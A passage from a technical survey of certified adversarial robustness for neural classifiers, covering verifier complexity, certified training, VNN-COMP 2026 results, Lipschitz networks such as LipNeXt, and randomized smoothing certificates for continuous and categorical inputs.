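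Linear relaxation cannot refute any unsatisfiable formula here without splitting. The upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \frac12)$ is $x_i/2$, and putting it into the formula for $y_2$ gives $x_i - 2 \cdot x_i/2 = 0$ for every $x_i$. The point with all inputs at 0.5 then meets both conditions in the relaxed problem. Splitting a unit at $x_i = \frac12$ fixes the truth value of one variable. On the lower side the term equals $x_i$, which forces $x_i = 0$, and on the upper side it equals $1 - x_i$, which forces $x_i = 1$. In the worst case the verifier has to try all $2^v$ combinations of truth values.

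The same difficulty arises for a detector with yes/no features if the certificate ignores fractional inputs, because the verifier then has to search among combinations of 0s and 1s.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many instances are much easier. The benchmark contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, with 2 to 100 variables and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Four tools settled all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a solution for each of the 50 formulas that have one, but could not prove that any of the other 50 has no solution. A certificate requires this second kind of proof.

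### Training networks that are easy to certify

A normally trained network tends to have many unstable units, because nothing in its training keeps the intervals narrow. Every unstable unit loosens the bound and adds a possible split. Adversarial training makes the network withstand attacks but does not make the proof easier.

Certified training puts the bound itself into the loss. De Palma and colleagues start from two losses for the same image. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds in the box. The verified loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ uses the lower bounds on the margins that IBP computes. The true worst-case loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ lies between them:

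$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}^* \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

Training on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ alone gives networks that are easy to certify but often wrong on clean images. The toy network suggests why. Its two units never add up to more than 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2, so training on the interval loss would shrink both units' weights even when the units do no harm. A network trained to avoid such combinations can represent fewer useful functions.

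MTL-IBP, one of the methods that De Palma and colleagues propose, takes a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

This $\alpha$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. The weighted average can be smaller than the true worst-case loss, but certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the best trade-offs had $\alpha$ near 0.5 at radius 8/255 and between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. A small weight on the interval loss is enough at the smaller radius, where branch and bound can do more of the verification.

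At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 63.24% certified accuracy. The best network trained with plain IBP in the same comparison reached 68.06% and 56.18%. At 8/255 the improvement was smaller, from 48.94% to 53.35% standard and from 34.97% to 35.44% certified. All these figures are probably slightly optimistic, because De Palma and colleagues chose their settings on the same images they used for evaluation, as is customary in the field.

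Evidence suggests that tighter relaxations give worse training losses than looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with linear relaxations consistently does worse than training with intervals. It cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. De Palma and colleagues also found that the closest approximation to the worst-case loss did not always produce the best network.

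Melis and colleagues also directly compare the two kinds of training. They trained a "teacher" on attacked images only, then a "student" of the same architecture on a mixture of two loss terms. One term pushes the student's class probabilities on an attacked image toward the teacher's on the clean image, and the other is the interval loss. Accuracy under attack in the table is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

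| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
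| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros come from only ten images per teacher, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten about one time in twenty. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks succeed on more than half of the images, so several of the ten were probably not robust. The MNIST result is stronger evidence because that teacher withstands attacks on nearly 94% of the digits, so most of the ten failures there must come from the difficulty of the proof.

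On MNIST, the student's certificates come with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they come with a loss of nearly 20 points of standard accuracy and 5 points of accuracy under attack.

### Verifiers in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and a 150-point penalty for each wrong answer, which does happen. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 regular benchmarks scored 100.

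| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Instances settled (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

The winner combines the methods above: linear bounds with optimised slopes, branch and bound with β-CROWN, and extra constraints that tighten the relaxation further. It also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new, and its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic.

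Some older problems are no longer difficult. One benchmark has 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The first verification runs on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, though some allow only a single pixel to change.

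Even the best tools can time out on networks from certified training. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each image was misclassified, was certified, had a counterexample, or timed out. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest robust accuracy that each network could have.

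| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
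| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the narrower network's. But the wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the narrower network's from 66.04% to 72.62%, so the wide network may be more robust. Nobody can tell until a verifier resolves the wide network's 1,433 timeouts. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

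The competition used 60 of these images, chosen to include 18 that had timed out in the earlier runs. α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then linear relaxation without branching, found 11 counterexamples but certified none of the images. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, the same tool settled 149 of 150 instances, so the need for branching depends heavily on the network and the perturbation set.

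### The gap between proofs and attacks

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. As with the minimal adversarial cost, a gap between the two can come from a loose proof or a weak attack.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the verification method caused much of the gap between certified accuracy and the upper bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network, the upper bound was 48%, but a verifier based on semidefinite programming certified only 22% of the inputs, in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier based on linear programming first, and the semidefinite verifier only on the inputs it could not certify, raised the total to 36% and took 72 minutes. Since the network was the same, at least 14 points of the original 26-point gap came from the verification. In theory,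 the semidefinite verifier should certify every input that the linear one can, but its solver failed to converge on some inputs.

For the six competition networks, the gap is much smaller. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the verifier found counterexamples for about 20% of the images, all of which the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. A perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy of 35.49% by at most 1.34 points. The student network of Melis and colleagues has a similarly small gap at this radius, 0.85 points between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy.

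Networks trained only against attacks keep more accuracy at the same radius, though this accuracy is measured under attack rather than proved. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 kept 47% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, more than 11 points above the 35.49% certified in 2026. Later attack-trained networks have done better, so the current gap is larger. Either these networks really are more robust and the available verifiers cannot prove it, or a stronger attack would lower their accuracy. The attacks of Athalye and colleagues broke six other defences, so most of the 47% is probably real. If so, certified training produces networks that are less robust than the best attack-trained ones, but whose robustness can be proved.

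The difference is even greater for larger images. De Palma and colleagues cite an accuracy under attack of 57.70% on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Their own best certified accuracy was 13.30%, on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and at a radius of only 1/255.

Verifiers already give an answer for nearly every image on networks like the competition's two at 8/255, so a faster verifier would help little. Raising certified accuracy requires a different network. SortNet, whose architecture limits how much its output can change when the input changes, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 5 points more than the best ReLU networks from certified training.

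## Certifying Euclidean distance with Lipschitz networks and Gaussian noise

SortNet is a Lipschitz network, built so that a known constant limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Such a network needs no separate verifier, because the margin and the constant give the certificate. SortNet's constant applies to L-infinity distance, but most Lipschitz networks use L2 (Euclidean) distance. Randomized smoothing also gives L2 certificates, and it works with any classifier by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input.

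### From a margin to a radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores for the input $x$. The function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Moving the input by a distance $r$ therefore moves the scores by at most $Lr$.

Suppose the network picks class $y$. Its lead over a rival class $j$ is $F_y - F_j$, which is the dot product of $F$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a change $\delta$ can reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The decision is safe for every change smaller than

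$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Computing this radius takes one run of the network, because the global constant is the same for all inputs and the developer needs to establish it only once. The local slope in Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, by contrast, is hard to bound for a large network.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

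### Keeping the constant at 1

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

This product can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs would give a bound above one million, although the true constant would still be 1.

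Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so a chain of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of their individual constants. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. Developers can add a penalty such as $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the training loss, but this only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so the constant may be slightly above 1. They can also train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and use $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ in the network. This matrix is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation whose angle the network learns, but training must compute the exponential, or a similar function, at every step.

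The remaining option is to start with orthogonal weights and allow only updates that keep them orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this by multiplying each weight matrix by a small rotation, $\exp(A)$, where $A^\top = -A$. Because the steps are small, $I + A + \tfrac12 A^2$ usually approximates the rotation well enough. The errors still add up, so *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

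The other parts of the network also have to preserve length as far as possible. ReLU never increases a distance, but it replaces negative values with zero, and later layers cannot recover them. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels (the numbers it stores for each image position) and leaves the rest unchanged.

Ordinary image networks use convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Such a convolution can do no more than shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, with equal numbers moving in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy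 on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input by each other. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have small margins, so training has to enlarge them. A common method subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the loss. With an offset of $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, the true class has the highest score after the subtraction only if the margin is large enough to certify radius $\varepsilon$.

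### LipNeXt's results

Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had fewer than 100 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with up to 2 billion parameters. The radii below are L2 distances, so within a radius of 36/255 an adversary can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each.

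| Dataset | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the full ImageNet, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second model of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

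The new design accounts for only part of the improvement. BRONet, an earlier network with 68 million parameters, certified 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at the three radii, and the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certified between 0.6 and 3.4 points more. On ImageNet at 36/255, an 86-million-parameter BRONet certified 37.6%, or 40.7% when its training data included generated images. LipNeXt beat the higher figure by half a point without generated images, but it had about 23 times as many parameters. The improvement at radius 1 is clearer. LipNeXt certified 22.4%, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%.

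A larger model can also do worse when there are too few training images. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter model had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, the base model. It uses $f$ to build a smoothed classifier $g$, which outputs the class that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

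$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The first guarantee for such a classifier came from Lecuyer and colleagues, according to Cohen and colleagues, who improved it to the best possible guarantee. The certificate applies to $g$ and does not cover $f$ deployed alone.

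The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise has a length of about $0.5\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 194$. An adversary who moves the image by a distance of 1 can change the distribution of noisy copies only by a limited amount, which limits how much the vote can change.

### The worst possible base model

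To turn this into a proof, suppose $f$ assigns class A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. When the adversary moves the input to $x + \delta$, the noisy copies form a cloud of the same shape around the new centre. We need the smallest share of this new cloud that $f$ could assign to A.

Since we know only $p_A$, we have to consider every classifier that gives A to this share of the old cloud. The worst one gives A to points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, tells us how to find it. Rank all points $z$ by the ratio of their density in the new cloud to their density in the old one, and assign A from the lowest ratio upwards until the region holds a share $p_A$ of the old cloud. (The same ranking works for noise that randomly replaces categories.)

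For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x) - \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio of the two Gaussian densities at $z$ depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier is therefore a linear one that gives A to everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

The rest of the calculation has only one dimension. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For the region to hold a share $p_A$ of the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The new centre is $\|\delta\|_2$ further along, so the share of A is still at least

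$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument with the ranking reversed, the runner-up class B, which starts with a share $p_B$, can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Class A stays ahead as long as its lower bound is above B's upper bound, which holds for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

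For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.326$. If the adversary moves the input by 1, class A still gets at least 63% of the votes.

$R$ is the largest radius that can be proved from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the linear classifier in the argument changes its decision just beyond $R$. The formula also gives the exact distance found earlier for the linear example with weights $(3, 4)$ and a score of 2. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 2.5, so $p_A = \Phi(0.8) \approx 0.79$ and $R = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. A neural network's boundary is rarely a plane perpendicular to the attack, so its smoothed version may be safe well beyond $R$.

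### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a shorter proof of the same radius in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They prove that for any base model, the transformed probability $G_c(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(P(f(x+\eta) = c)\big)$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$. The lead $G_A - G_B$ therefore has Lipschitz constant at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the lead by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$. Smoothing bounds the Lipschitz constant by averaging over noise, whereas LipNeXt bounds it through the weights.

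The transformation gives a much larger radius for confident votes. The untransformed probability is also Lipschitz, with constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, but this gives a radius of only 0.31 in the example above instead of 1.16. The probability changes much more slowly near 0 and 1 than at its steepest, and $\Phi^{-1}$ corrects for this.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

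1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often this class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$, a value that exceeds the true $p_A$ with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. If $\underline{p_A} > \tfrac12$, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

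The second step needs new copies because reusing the votes from the first step would overestimate the share of a class that won partly by luck. If the first step guesses the wrong class, the guarantee still holds, because that class's true share is at most one half and the procedure abstains with probability at least 99.9%.

The last step assumes that all remaining votes go to a single rival, so $p_B = 1 - \underline{p_A}$. This is always safe but can miss a valid certificate. If A's true vote share is 45% and no other class gets more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.5$, but the procedure will almost certainly abstain.

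Sampling also reduces the certified radius. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.163 to 1.145. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which limits the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ to about 1.91, even for a base model that always gives the same answer. A million copies would raise the limit only to 2.17.

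This limit matters for one-hot features, where replacing one category moves the input a Euclidean distance of 1.41 and replacing two moves it 2. At $\sigma = 0.5$ with 100,000 noisy copies, a Gaussian certificate can therefore cover one replaced category but never two.

Computing the decision of $g$ without a radius takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues test whether the leading class is significantly ahead of the runner-up and abstain if it isn't. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary can make abstentions much more common with a change slightly smaller than $R$, by bringing the vote close to a tie. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only which class would win with unlimited copies.

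### Larger images and the L-infinity norm

If every pixel value changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the change has L2 length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. An L2 radius $R$ therefore also certifies an L-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. For $R = 1.16$, this is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, and only about 0.8/255 on ImageNet.

Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 certificate requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The best smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues certify 24% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75, while at 8/255 the ReLU network in VNN-COMP 2026 certifies 35.49% and SortNet certifies 40.39%. The results are much closer at 2/255, which corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.43. Salman and colleagues certify 58% at an L2 radius of 0.5, or 63% with additional training data, and MTL-IBP certifies 63.24% at 2/255.

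A different kind of noise would not remove the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved this for a wide class of distributions that add independent noise to each value. For $p > 2$, the largest certifiable Lp radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$, or $1/\sqrt{d}$ for L-infinity. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, while uniform noise from an L-infinity ball does worse, with a rate of $1/d$.

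*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class. No such method can certify more than trivial accuracy at L-infinity radii above the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Methods that collect more information about the base model can fall outside the theorem, but the paper estimates that one of them needs 100 times as much computation as ordinary smoothing. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes another such method, double sampling, as a possible solution that also needs more computing time.

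Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same photograph remains recognisable under stronger noise because neighbouring pixels are similar. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each pixel into 16. Averaging these 16 divides the noise by 4, so the larger picture can tolerate about four times the $\sigma$. The L2 radius and $\sqrt{d}$ then both grow fourfold, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. A larger input helps only if the additional values repeat information in the others, as they do in an enlarged picture.

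For L2 itself, Gaussian smoothing has no such problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the certified L2 radius that contains the factor $5/\sqrt{d}$, and concludes that the radius shrinks as the dimension grows. But the bound's other factor is the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise this is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the $\sqrt{d}$ cancels and the limit is roughly $5\sigma$ in any high dimension.

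### Cost, guarantee and accuracy

A Lipschitz network restricts the architecture but needs little computation to certify a prediction, while smoothing works with any base model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that smoothing needs hundreds to thousands of runs of the network for each prediction, which rules out real-time use.

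| | LipNeXt | Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Network runs per certificate | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | At least 99.9% confidence for each input |
| Model | Only layers with constant 1 | Any classifier |
| Standard accuracy on ImageNet | 41.0% | 57% (Cohen and colleagues) |
| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at L2 radius 1 | 22.4% | 37% (Cohen and colleagues), 45% (Salman and colleagues) |

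Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with smoothing. The usual test set of 50,000 images would have taken 64 days at that speed, so they certified only 500. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the lead over LipNeXt.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it requires many more samples. The first point depends on the application and on how many inputs the system certifies, since the errors accumulate. The second is overstated. When the vote is unanimous, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many copies for the same radius. With the number of copies fixed at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the largest certifiable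 radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ from 1.91 to 1.82. The deterministic guarantee holds only if the weights are actually orthogonal. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes this depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10. Without additional data, the classifiers of Salman and colleagues certify 73% at a radius of 0.25, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 73.2% at 0.14. With additional data, the smoothed classifiers certify 81% and LipNeXt 81.7% at the same radii. Salman and colleagues choose the best model for each radius, which favours smoothing somewhat, but the difference in radius is large.

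The accuracy of a smoothed classifier depends on how well its base model handles noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, since a model trained only on clean images may fail on noisy ones. Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, standard accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$. Salman and colleagues improved the base model by attacking the smoothed classifier during training and using noisy copies of the attacked images as training data. They computed certificates with the same sampling procedure, so the guarantee holds however the base model was trained.

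Denoised smoothing avoids training a classifier from scratch, as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) explains. A separate model first removes the noise from each copy, and an existing classifier then labels the result. The proof needs no assumption about $f$, so it also holds when $f$ is a denoiser followed by a classifier, even if the denoiser makes mistakes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have improved smoothing further. The 2019 figures therefore probably understate smoothing's current lead in certified accuracy.

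## Certifying how many categorical features or graph edges may change

Gaussian noise works poorly for one-hot data. Replacing $r$ categories moves the vector a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2r}$, so the radius of 1.16 from the earlier example (99% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.5$) does not cover even one replacement. Yes/no features do slightly better if each is stored as a single 0 or 1, because $r$ changes then move the vector only $\sqrt{r}$, and the same radius covers one change but not two.

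The Gaussian proof also covers base models that are irrelevant to discrete data. Its worst case may be a model whose output depends on whether a noisy value is 0.37 or 0.41, although real inputs contain only 0s and 1s. Noise that changes categories into other categories avoids this problem, and its certificates directly limit the number of changed features, which is the L0 distance.

### Random replacement

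In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Lee, Yuan and colleagues keep each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with another of its possible values, chosen at random. The prediction is the base model's most common output over many such copies, as with Gaussian noise.

As in the Gaussian case, the proof ranks the noisy outcomes by the ratio of their probability under $x'$ to their probability under $x$. The worst base model again assigns class A to the outcomes with the lowest ratios first, until A has its share $p_A$ of the votes. With discrete noise, many outcomes have the same ratio, so the proof can treat those outcomes as one group.

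Suppose there are two classes, each feature is yes/no, the noise flips each feature with probability 0.1, and the adversary changes one feature. All the other features have the same values in $x$ and $x'$, so their probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving two groups of noisy inputs.

| Noisy value of the changed feature | Share of copies of $x$ | Share of copies of $x'$ | Ratio |
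|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| Adversary's value | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The worst model fills the groups greedily, starting with the lowest ratio. The first group takes up 0.9 of A's votes and is worth only 0.1 after the change. The remaining $p_A - 0.9$ must go into the second group, where each vote counts nine times as much. Class A therefore keeps at least

$$0.1 + 9\,(p_A - 0.9).$$

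This is above one half when $p_A > 0.944$. If A starts with 0.95 of the votes, it keeps at least $0.1 + 9 \times 0.05 = 0.55$.

Two changed features give three groups.

| Changed features that show their original value | Share of copies of $x$ | Share of copies of $x'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1/81 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 |

The first two groups account for 0.99 of the votes before the change and 0.19 after it. The rest of A's majority must come from the last group, so A needs $0.19 + 81\,(p_A - 0.99) > 0.5$, or $p_A > 0.9938$.

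Nobody has to try every pair of features. The calculation is the same whichever two the adversary picks, so one threshold covers them all.

### How much the discrete proof gains

Lee and colleagues also show how to compare the two proofs on the same classifier. If we add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.39$ to each yes/no feature and round the result to 0 or 1, each feature flips with probability 0.1. The smoothed classifier then has both a Gaussian and a discrete certificate. The discrete one is never smaller, because its worst case is taken only over base models that use the rounded values as input.

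| Changed features | Vote needed, discrete proof | Vote needed, Gaussian proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9444 | 0.9948 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | 0.99986 |
| 3 | 0.99931 | 0.999995 |
| 4 | 0.99992 | 0.9999998 |

With 100,000 noisy copies, the highest vote share that can be proven is 0.99993, so at this noise level the discrete proof can certify at most four changes and the Gaussian proof at most two.

Lee and colleagues compared the discrete and Gaussian proofs on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. For the same smoothed network, the discrete proof certified 53.9% of the digits against changes to any three pixels, and the Gaussian proof certified 27.2%. Training a separate network on Gaussian noise raised the Gaussian figure to 46.4%.

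They then tested every change of one or two pixels to measure how much robustness the discrete proof misses. The network withstood every one-pixel change on 95.4% of the digits, while the proof certified 92.1%. For two-pixel changes, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The proof uses only the vote share, so it must also hold for base models far worse than the real one. In another experiment, with smoothed decision trees that use each feature at most once, the exact worst-case vote after one change differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average.

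With more than two categories, the noise can also produce a value that is neither the original nor the adversary's. Suppose a payment card has four types, and the noise keeps the type with probability 0.7 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.1. If the adversary changes the card's type, a noisy copy shows one of the other two types with probability 0.2. Such copies are equally likely from both inputs, so they form a group with ratio 1. Filling the groups in order gives a threshold of $p_A > 0.929$.

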